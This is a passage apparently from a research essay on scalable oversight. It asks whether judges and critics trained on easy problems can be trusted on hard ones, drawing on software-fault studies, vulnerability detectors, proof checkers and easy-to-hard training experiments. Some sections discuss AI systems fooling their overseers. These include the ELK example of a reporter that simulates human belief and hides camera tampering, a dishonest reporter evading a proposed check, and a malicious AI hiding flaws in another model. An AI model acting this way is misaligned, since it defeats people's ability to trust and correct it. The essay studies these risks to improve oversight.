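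Other bugs appear only when several ordinary conditions occur together. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. Both settings are familiar and only the combination is new. The courier theorem covers new combinations only if effects add, and a failure that needs both settings breaks that assumption, just as a shortcut on one route would. Someone who can only press the buttons has to try that pair to find the bug, but someone who reads the code can tell from the language's rules how the parts combine. Interaction is therefore a covered axis for a judge that reads code and has learned those rules, but not for one that sees only test results.

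A bug can also belong to a kind that nobody has identified yet. For example, a program might always return the right answer but take slightly longer on some inputs than on others. A reviewer in 1990 who looked only for wrong answers would have approved it. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that such timing differences can reveal secret keys, and reviewers of encryption software have had to consider timing ever since. The 1990 reviewer could not have learned to check timing from a theorem about length or combination.

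Finally, whether code is wrong may depend on an intention that the code doesn't state. Suppose a library's program sends a reminder three days before a book is due, so the reminder for a book due on Monday goes out on Friday. If the library meant three working days, it should have gone out on Wednesday. The same code is correct under one intention and faulty under the other, so no rule that takes only the code as input can be right in both cases. Extrapolation theory doesn't cover this kind of difference either, and a missing specification limits human judges as well as machines.

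### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

The best evidence that many bugs are new combinations of known factors comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its researchers went through records of software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each one. For the microwave oven, the number is two. Kuhn and colleagues compared results from several kinds of software:

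| Software | Failures that few conditions could cause | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% needed one or two | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | More than 70% needed one or two | 6 |
| Planning software on a NASA spacecraft | Testing all pairs found over 80% of some classes of bug and about half of others | Not studied |
| Operating system functions | Testing single values found more than 80% of the detected errors | Not reported |

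They also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. In all the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions to occur. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in other investigations, testing all pairs could find between 50% and 97% of faults.

If this pattern is general, testers need far fewer tests than the number of possible inputs suggests. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, which is far too many to test. But there are only 4,845 ways to choose four of the 20 settings, and each choice has 10⁴ combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test sets all 20 values, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. With no overlap, 10,000 tests would cover them all. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would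 be enough in practice. If no failure needs more than four conditions, those tests will trigger every failure.

A bug that depends on few conditions can still be hard for a reviewer to see. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a single condition, a horizontal velocity greater than that of Ariane 4. A reviewer who had only the code could not have known how fast the new rocket would fly. The reviewer would have been missing a fact about the world, not a new concept or a rare combination of conditions.

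### Failures that nobody recorded

These figures come almost entirely from failures that someone noticed. Suppose each condition holds in one use out of ten, independently of the others. A bug that needs two conditions will then show up about once in 100 uses, and a bug that needs twelve about once in a trillion. Even if a program contained equal numbers of both, the records would contain many of the first and probably none of the second. The medical records may also be selective because only 109 of the 342 recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and the rest could well be the more complicated ones.

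If this objection were right, we might expect failures in finished products to take more conditions to trigger, since developers would already have found the easy bugs. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) listed this as an open question in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. Two years later, Kuhn and colleagues found the opposite in their data, but warned that they had few systems to compare. Failures in software still under development were harder to trigger than those in products already in use.

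Exhaustive testing answers the objection better because it covers every combination, however rare. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. But exhaustive testing is possible only for programs with few inputs, and a program with eight inputs can't have a bug that depends on twelve. So the objection still stands for large programs. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

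The counts also leave out the order of events. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft failed in 1997 after a complex series of events in which critical processes blocked one another. Kuhn and colleagues note that testing combinations of values may work less well for software that depends on such sequences.

### The leaks disclosed in 2018

In January 2018 several groups of researchers announced that most modern processors could leak private data through flaws they named Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's output doesn't change. But the discarded work still affects which data remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and this changes how long later operations take. The researchers showed that these timing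 differences could reveal data that a program should not be able to read.

Processors in ordinary computers had worked this way since the mid-1990s, and specialists had known for over a decade that timing can reveal what is in a cache. More than one group found the flaws independently at about the same time. So for people who knew processors well, the idea could be defined briefly in familiar terms, but nobody had used it before.

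A reviewer who thought only in terms of a programming language could not have defined the concept. The language's rules determine a program's results but don't cover caches or discarded guesses. Under those rules, two programs that give the same results are equivalent, even if one leaks information and the other doesn't. More practice with longer programs or new combinations of statements could not have revealed the difference.

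Trusted labels would have made matters worse, because a panel of experts before 2018 would have marked the affected code as safe, and a judge trained on their labels would have learned to approve it. Physicists in 1880 would have affirmed the aether in the same way. Once someone had identified the new kind of flaw, finding more examples became ordinary work, and after the announcement researchers soon found a family of related leaks.

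### Detectors tested on unfamiliar kinds of flaw

Researchers can imitate this situation by training a detector on some kinds of flaw and testing it on others. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues did this with small neural networks in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022). They sorted security flaws into five groups, including reading outside a block of memory, miscalculating a value, and misusing a resource such as a file. All but one of the detectors usually did much worse on groups they had not trained on.

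This doesn't show that the new groups needed new concepts, because the detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar projects. On code from projects absent from training, the average F1 score fell by 0.11, and the largest drop was 0.32. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most flaws and raises few false alarms. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that the detectors relied partly on a project's style and naming. For several designs, misused resources were the hardest group even when they were in the training data, possibly because the code that acquires a resource is often far from the code that releases it.

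Later tests of similar detectors were just as discouraging. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.09 on vulnerabilities more recent than the training data. Some detectors flagged almost every function, and about 2% of their alarms were correct. Better data can help a great deal, though. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that detectors trained on most existing datasets generalised poorly to a benchmark of 25 dangerous kinds of flaw. A detector trained on a new dataset reached an accuracy of 0.767 on that benchmark, higher than the 0.584 it reached on held-out data from the new dataset.

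Letting the model reason made a larger difference. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to find software flaws listed in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. The training data excluded 6 of the 24 flaw types in the Python test, 14 of the 45 in the C and C++ test, and all Java code. One version learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and another learned to answer directly. The table gives both versions' F1 scores.

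| Model | Python, all types | Python, withheld types | C/C++, all types | C/C++, withheld types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Before training | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The version without reasoning did better overall in both Python and C/C++, but its score fell sharply on the withheld bug types. On those types in Python, it did worse than before training. The version with reasoning did about as well on the withheld types as on all types. A detector that fails on a new type may therefore need a better way of using what it has learned, so failures like those Steenhoek and colleagues found are weak evidence that a concept is missing.

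But the success doesn't show that the model acquired new concepts either. Nie and colleagues withheld these types only from the last stage of training, and the model had already read a lot of text about code. The model also had to give a flaw's number in the catalogue, which nobody can work out by reading a program. Whenever it gave the right number for a withheld type, it must have learned that number earlier. Nie and colleagues argue that the ability came from their training because the original model did poorly, but that model could also have had the knowledge and rarely used it. People also supplied some of the concepts. The training examples came from larger models, and where those models kept failing, the researchers wrote 73 notes on how to recognise particular types. The Python result also rests on few examples, since the whole test has only 142 pieces of code.

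*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models can represent something about a flaw without reporting it. Wiryadi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on four types of flaw and tested it on real vulnerabilities of other types, giving it each faulty function and its repaired version. Where the repair had changed a single function, the probe rated the faulty version as riskier in 61% to 67% of cases across five models. Guessing would give 50%. When he asked the models directly, they gave the same written verdict on both versions 72% to 97% of the time.

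It is less clear what the probe detects. Repairs often add a check, so a probe that responded to any missing check could score above 50% without representing the particular flaw. Nie and colleagues found that their model readily learned shortcuts when its only safe examples were repaired code. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model labelled nearly all code in some categories as vulnerable, including the safe examples, apparently because it relied on patterns that often accompany such flaws.

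### A critic trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to point out errors in code, shows what happens when some kinds of bug are much more common in training than others. It trained mostly on bugs planted by OpenAI's contractors. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then tested CriticGPT on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and a person had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those written by people in 63% of comparisons.

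This is successful transfer, but mostly from harder bugs to easier ones, because the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. For oversight, we need transfer from easier bugs to harder ones. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing this when they collected competition problems where people struggled to tell working programs from failing ones. An early version of the critic gave no significant help on those problems.

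McAleese and colleagues also noticed that after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Training had given it little reason to mention these errors, so it may have left them out even though it could still recognise them. Training a judge on labels for a narrow set of bugs can therefore make it less useful on other kinds, even kinds it understood before. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, and most of their code samples were short.

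### What AI bug finders found in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla as saying that AI-written bug reports went from "unwanted slop" to very good within a few months. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security-sensitive bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, then found another 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's engineers had found no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

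The results for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, were more modest. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 176,000 lines of code. His team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation already described. Whether those three were vulnerabilities depended on what the developers intended, which the code alone didn't show.

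But curl was an unusually hard test, because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg finds AI tools far better than older analysers, partly because they can detect when code contradicts its own comments or an internet protocol's specification. So they can check code against an intention that someone has written down elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting them, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less certain whether it was much better at finding them. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found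 many of the same flaws with that much computing. Epoch AI thinks the clearer gain was fewer false alarms, partly because a model that can demonstrate a flaw can confirm that it is real. The demonstration therefore serves as a trusted label that the code is flawed.

The accounts agree that the flaws were of known types. Stenberg had seen no AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of established ones, and Epoch AI notes that Mozilla found no entirely new classes. These findings also weaken the objection about unrecorded failures, since Stenberg writes that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, and these bugs, found by reading code, were of familiar kinds too. However, part of the analysis of curl looked for variants of the project's own past vulnerabilities, and such a search would probably miss a new kind of flaw.

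Finding subtle flaws like these doesn't seem to require a concept the models lack. The models had read about the known types during their earlier training, and the hard part was noticing another instance in a large program. A judge trained on easy bugs could plausibly find such flaws if its earlier training had covered their types and it hadn't learned from its labels to ignore them.

Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability in software like Firefox, because people designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about it. The leaks of 2018 are a difficult case for this argument because they arose in the processor, beneath the software, where dividing a program into understandable parts gave no protection. Mozilla also acknowledges that its argument depends on people continuing to understand the code, which may become too complex for them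 as AI writes more of it.

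## Judging a solution compared with finding one

Finding a solution may require a new concept even when judging it does not. Few reviewers in 2017 could have thought of the processor leaks, but anyone could have watched a demonstration program read out data it should not have had. Similarly, a model that has learned only to add lacks the concept of a divisor, but if someone else supplies 7 and 13 as factors of 91, it can check them by adding seven 13s.

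Premise 2 can therefore fail for the solver and still hold for the judge. Because an overseer mostly needs the judge, much of the argument for easy-to-hard training could still hold.

### What a proof checker does

A formal proof checker, such as Lean's, tests every line of a proof against a fixed, finite list of rules. Here is a proof, in simplified notation, that doubling any whole number gives an even number, where "even" is a new term.

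1. Definition: "x is even" means "x = k + k for some whole number k".
2. n + n = n + n, because everything equals itself.
3. n + n is even, by line 2 and the definition, with n in place of k.

On line 1, the checker confirms that "even" has no earlier meaning and that the definition uses only known terms. On line 2, it compares the two sides symbol by symbol. On line 3, it replaces x with n + n and k with n in the definition, gets "n + n = n + n", and finds that statement on line 2. If line 3 had been "n + 1 is even", the same substitution would have given "n + 1 = n + n". No earlier line contains that, so the checker would have rejected the proof.

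The checker doesn't need to understand evenness. It would accept the same proof if "purple" replaced "even" throughout. Galois's definition of a group takes more symbols but has to pass the same tests, so a harder theorem only means more lines to check, whatever concepts the proof introduces. Computers could therefore certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before people understood it.

Proof checking is thus a hard task whose difficulty grows with length, which the theory covers. A transformer that answers immediately may fall outside the length guarantee, because comparing two long expressions is much like checking whether one string is a copy of another. But the theorem of Kraus and colleagues would cover a transformer that was trained on correct runs of a checker and wrote out its steps. In practice nobody needs a neural network for this, since the checker is an ordinary program.

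Networks can also learn to judge solutions without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers a judge that scores a solution by how much training has raised the model's probability of producing it. The paper proves that such a judge can separate right solutions from wrong ones even if training has raised the probability of producing a right one by no more than a fixed factor. If that factor is ten and the model found a solution once in a billion attempts before training, it finds one at most once in 100 million attempts afterward.

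Finding a fast way to check a solution may take an idea of its own, however. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that using a judge helped more on Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is far easier than filling it in, than on tasks such as multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers). Matrix products can also be checked quickly, by a method the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s, although the paper states that no such shortcut exists. To check whether A × B = C, a judge picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so ten rounds miss it less than once in a thousand. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, each round takes about three million multiplications, while a judge who doesn't know the method has to redo the whole calculation, which takes a billion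 by the schoolbook method.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

The lecture slides in the University of Waterloo's *W13 Review* state, "You can only verify what you have specified." A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its final statement, but somebody has to decide whether that statement is the intended one.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes it as "beyond every number there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2". Here p and q can be the same prime, so Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes establishes the statement, and a checker will accept it. To catch the mistake, the judge has to know what the conjecture means and notice that the wording allows p and q to be equal. But the judge has to read only the statement and the definitions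 it uses, not the definitions of concepts that appear only in the proof.

A judge of code has to know what the users want, which the code may not state, as with the library's reminders. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) explains why this dependence on people causes a theoretical problem. Classical results show that a weak checker can verify very long calculations by questioning a powerful prover, but they do not extend to calculations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. Efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary sources of this kind.

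To decide whether a research result matters, a judge has to know what was already known, which other questions the result affects, and what people could do with it. Some of this may become clear only years later. Leike is similarly unsure whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies work.

Informal arguments are harder still to judge because they leave steps out. To find a gap, the judge has to know which cases the argument must cover and whether someone could fill in the missing steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. An open model acting as judge accepted the step, but human experts rejected it. A solver can also write "it is easy to see that" in place of the hardest part of a proof, and the judge may then need every concept that the solver needed.

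### Judges trained on easier problems

In their 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues trained solvers and judges on levels 1 to 3 of competition mathematics. Both were versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The solver made many attempts at each test problem. In an ordinary vote, the most common answer wins. In a weighted vote, each attempt counts in proportion to the judge's score for it. On one level 4 problem about a polygon, 132 attempts gave the answer 0 and 94 gave the right answer, 15. The judge's scores totaled 0.03 for the attempts that answered 0 and 17.3 for those that answered 15, so the weighted vote chose 15.

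On a test of 500 problems from all five levels, the larger solver scored 46.0% with an ordinary vote among 256 attempts and 52.5% when the judge ranked 1,024 attempts. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over ordinary voting on the harder problems, and Sun and colleagues concluded that judges generalise from easy to hard better than solvers do.

Using the judge to train the solver helped much less. The table shows the smaller model's results with one attempt at each problem.

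| Training of the solver | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the judge's scores added | 45.4% | 14.9% |

On the test's 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, the judge raised the score from 14.1% to 14.9%, a gain of two problems. The gain was also two problems with a different set of training solutions. Such a judge is better used to choose among many attempts, but it can only pick out a right answer that the solver has already produced.

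Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. A judge trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts by the larger model. This raised the model's success rate from 6.0% to 10.7% on problems like those in job interviews, and from one to three out of 100 on competition problems.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports a more demanding test on code. A judge model sees two to five programs, exactly one of which is fully correct, and has to pick that one without running any of them. In training, the wrong programs passed at most half of the test cases. On new lists of the same kind, a judge with 14 billion parameters chose correctly 88.0% of the time. On harder lists, where the wrong programs passed between 70% and 90% of the test cases, it scored 66.8%, while guessing would give 32.1%. Some of this drop would probably remain even after training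 on the harder lists, because their programs are more alike. Allowing the judge about four times as much reasoning in training had raised its score on these lists from 54.6% to 66.8%, so part of the difficulty came from too little careful work rather than missing concepts.

Models quickly became better at judging mathematical solutions during 2025. In April, *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reported that models could not reliably tell correct olympiad solutions from ones with obvious fallacies. In October, Pandit and colleagues published a test based on 1,860 steps from leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps. A specialised judge that had led an earlier, easier test scored 78.3 at finding the first error on that test but only 37.3 on the new one, and the weakest judges approved nearly every step.

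Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a judge that approves every step is right whenever the step is correct, so its accuracy equals the solver's success rate. The comparison therefore shows only that the models judged steps better than automatic approval would.

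Judges struggle on hard problems partly because they solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 general-purpose models as judges and found that they recognised correct solutions less often as problems got harder. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge that works this way needs every concept the solver needs and gains nothing from being given the solution.

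Better solvers also make errors that are harder to catch. One judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model carrying an early mistake consistently through a well-organised argument, whereas weak models often contradict themselves. So a judge trained on easy problems may have learned to spot contradictions that a capable solver no longer produces.

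The most recent results still show a gap on hard problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge without the answer key was as useful as the key for training a solver on a full set of competition problems, but it was worse than the key on the 1,758 problems that the solver usually got wrong at first. These problems most resemble the ones oversight is meant for, although they all have known answers.

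### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Hopes for learned judges rest on the broader claim that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Leike defends this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Leike thinks the claim probably holds for alignment research too, in which case people could leave AI to produce the research and concentrate on evaluating it.

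His evidence from academic research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees that share a false belief will also agree.

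Leike accepts that judging a solution is not always easier than finding one. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is genuine. Code that may be dangerous to run could be harder to review than to rewrite from scratch. A malicious AI system could hide a flaw in another model by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the flaw.

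The post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution seems easier than finding one because people consider problems selected for having easily checked answers. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Comments below the post apply the objection to oversight. To approve a piece of code as secure, a judge has to rule out every possible flaw, including any that someone may be trying to hide. On this view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

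The main reply is that overseers don't have to search for flaws alone. Another AI system can search, and a flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. Leike makes the same argument about bugs. The commenter who gives this reply had looked at entries from a contest for deceptive code and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once shown them. An overseer can also send back any program whose behaviour is not obvious and ask for a clearer one.

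The reply is convincing about confirming flaws, but the critic still has to find them. As another commenter points out, fixing every bug an AI system reports doesn't show that none remain. Finding a flaw is itself a problem to solve, so the critic may need a concept it never learned in training, as with the processor leaks, even if the overseer reading its report does not.

Sending work back avoids this problem if the overseer accepts only solutions that come with a complete, checkable argument. The solver then has to find the concepts and the proof, and the judge needs only the checker's fixed rules. This can work for theorems and for exactly stated properties of programs. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* gives a precise sense in which finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking them. But nobody yet knows how to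 write a complete, checkable argument that a model is honest, so an overseer who insisted on one would have to send back every claim that a model is honest, including the true ones.

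## Tests that could show which kind of difficulty a problem has

When a claim has no complete, checkable argument, an overseer has to rely on a trained judge. If that judge learned only from easy problems, whether to trust it on hard ones depends on how the two kinds of problem differ. Its record on easy problems may not be enough to decide, because two rules for judging can agree on every easy problem and still disagree on hard ones.

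### A sine curve and a polynomial

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function is

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

Between −π and π, the polynomial is almost the same as sin x. At x = π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007. Beyond π, the gap grows quickly. The sine is 0 again at 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. A network that received x as its input had an average error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. A network of the same design that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The second network's success is unsurprising because sin x was the answer, but the errors inside the training range could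 not have shown which network would extrapolate.

A network with a worse rule can even fit the training data better. In a related experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave one network sine and cosine inputs with the right frequency and another the same inputs with the frequency wrong by 10%. The second network's error was slightly lower than the first's inside the training range (0.004 against 0.008) but about 30 times as large outside it.

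Two rules are observationally equivalent on the training range, up to a tolerance ε, if their root-mean-square difference there is at most ε. Suppose each training label includes random noise with standard deviation σ, and we have n labels and want to know which of the two rules produced them. Any method of choosing will be right more often under one rule than under the other, or equally often under both. Aguilar and colleagues prove that in the less favourable case its chance of being right is at most

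Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With 10,000 samples and a difference one thousandth the size of the noise, √n is 100 and ε/σ is 0.001, so the bound is Φ(0.05), or about 52%. No method is guaranteed to do more than slightly better than tossing a coin. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy would take at least 10.8 million samples.

The bound is uninformative when there is no noise, because any difference between the rules then shows up in the labels. The sine experiment had no noise, so the labels distinguished the sine from the polynomial. The network that received x failed instead because it could fit the training range closely without learning a function that repeats.

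### Labels just past the boundary

A small amount of data from outside the training range can show which of the two rules is correct, even when a large amount from inside cannot. Suppose the difference between the rules grows by σ per unit of distance beyond the boundary. In a strip 0.1 units wide, their root-mean-square difference is 0.1σ/√3, or about 0.058σ, which is 58 times the difference inside the range. With 10,000 samples from the strip instead, the best method identifies the correct rule 99.8% of the time.

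In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between sine and cosine inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and plain x. Cross-validation, the usual method, holds back parts of the training data in turn and selects the inputs that best predict them. It selected the sine and cosine inputs in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial set in the rest. Scoring the options on points just outside the training range selected the sine and cosine inputs in every trial.

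In oversight, the boundary is the limit of what people can label, so labels for the hardest problems they can manage are far more useful than extra labels for easy ones. But the method can only help choose among rules that someone has thought of, and only if those rules start to give different answers soon after the boundary. For example, a rule that adds correctly up to a billion and returns zero above that would pass any test on four-digit sums.

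### The truth and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem for AI oversight. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense represent the tampering, since it predicts the resulting video correctly. The developers therefore train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

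People can train the reporter only on simple cases where they know what happened. Two different reporters would do equally well on these. The direct translator looks up what the system predicts about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator reports what a person who saw the video would believe. If people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers, so no number of such cases can separate them. If people ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

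Both reporters have the concept of a diamond being in a room. A judge may have every concept it needs and still have learned to answer a different question, so showing that it lacks no concept would not be enough to show that it is trustworthy.

Christiano and colleagues consider getting labels from just past the boundary. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that simulates the observer, but not against one that simulates a person who checks all hundred. That second reporter goes wrong only when the AI exploits something that no human understands, including the people supplying the labels, such as an unknown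 fact about transistors.

Other proposals try to favour the direct translator without new labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a human simulator would keep saying the diamond is safe. A dishonest reporter could get around this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that a person would consider possible.

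Current models also pick up the wrong rule, though a less elaborate one. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that used either no labels or only labels for easy statements, such as which of two numbers is larger. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The methods' confidence was about as high on political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics, which means low confidence isn't a reliable warning.

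### What five tests should show

If the hard problems either are longer versions of the easy ones or need a concept that training never supplied, and nothing else interferes, we would expect five tests to give the following results.

| Test | Longer versions of easy problems | An absent concept |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one difficulty bin and test on the others | Gains shrink gradually | Gains stop abruptly |
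| Compare easy-trained and hard-trained models | Similar accuracy on hard problems | The hard-trained model does much better |
| Use problems solved after the training data ended | Some successes | Failure |
| Add a few hard examples | They repair the failure | They make little difference |
| Rewrite known solutions in the trained vocabulary | Familiar steps, repeated more often | An enormous solution, or none |

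### Transfer across difficulty bins

The first test is to train a model on one difficulty bin and plot how much it improves on each of the others. Kordi and colleagues did this and found that transfer weakens as the bins get further apart in difficulty.

An abrupt stop is weaker evidence of a missing concept than it looks. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote physics problems in which the background knowledge required and the work of carrying out the solution vary separately. Their easy, medium and hard sets draw on the same list of topics and differ mainly in that work. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the easy set.

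| Problems | Before training | After training on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 43.2% |
| Hard | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The model improved as much on medium problems as on easy ones, but hardly at all on hard ones, although the topics were the same. Part of the explanation is that hard problems have 2.8 parts on average. If the model had a 43.2% chance of solving each part and needed all of them, it would solve about 9.5% of the hard problems (0.432^2.8). It did worse than that, possibly because the hard problems give little guidance and the model has to supply more of the physics itself. So missing knowledge may account for some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from the shape of the curve.

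Advanced concepts didn't make problems harder in this experiment either. Within the easy set, the model did best on postgraduate topics, both before and after training. Woodward and colleagues suspect that the AI model that wrote the problems made up for the advanced subject matter by asking for simpler steps.

A limit on answer length can also make models fail abruptly as problems get harder. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that models trained on graph problems failed on medium and hard ones, whether they had trained on easy problems or a mixture, because the limit left too little room for answers about larger graphs.

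A gradual decline in accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose 10% of the problems in the second bin need a new idea, 20% in the third, 30% in the fourth, and so on. A model that never learns the idea will get steadily worse from bin to bin, just as it would if the problems were only getting longer.

The test needs trusted labels in every bin, so it can't measure the curve for problems that nobody can label. To extend the curve to those problems, we would have to assume that the decline keeps the same shape. That is a structural assumption about the difficulty, and the test was meant to show whether we should make such an assumption.

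### Easy-trained and hard-trained models

The second test compares training on easy data with training on hard data, measuring both by performance on hard problems. When Hase and colleagues made this comparison, easy data usually gave most of the benefit of hard data.

Studies that used reinforcement learning have mostly found the opposite. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided problems into five levels of difficulty. Models trained on the top two levels could also solve easier problems, while those trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder ones. On the counting problems in *Learning from Less*, models trained on easy questions failed on harder ones, but models trained on a mixture did about equally well at every level.

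These differences suggest that hard problems provide something that easy ones don't. It could be a concept, but it could also be practice at writing long solutions or at trying another approach when one fails. *POPE* (2026) compares training on hard problems alone with training on 256 hard and 256 easy ones. Progress with the mixture was faster at first but levelled off sooner, and the resulting model solved fewer hard problems within 32 attempts. The mixture also contained hard problems, so an absent concept can't explain the worse result, and the easy problems must have interfered with learning from the hard ones.

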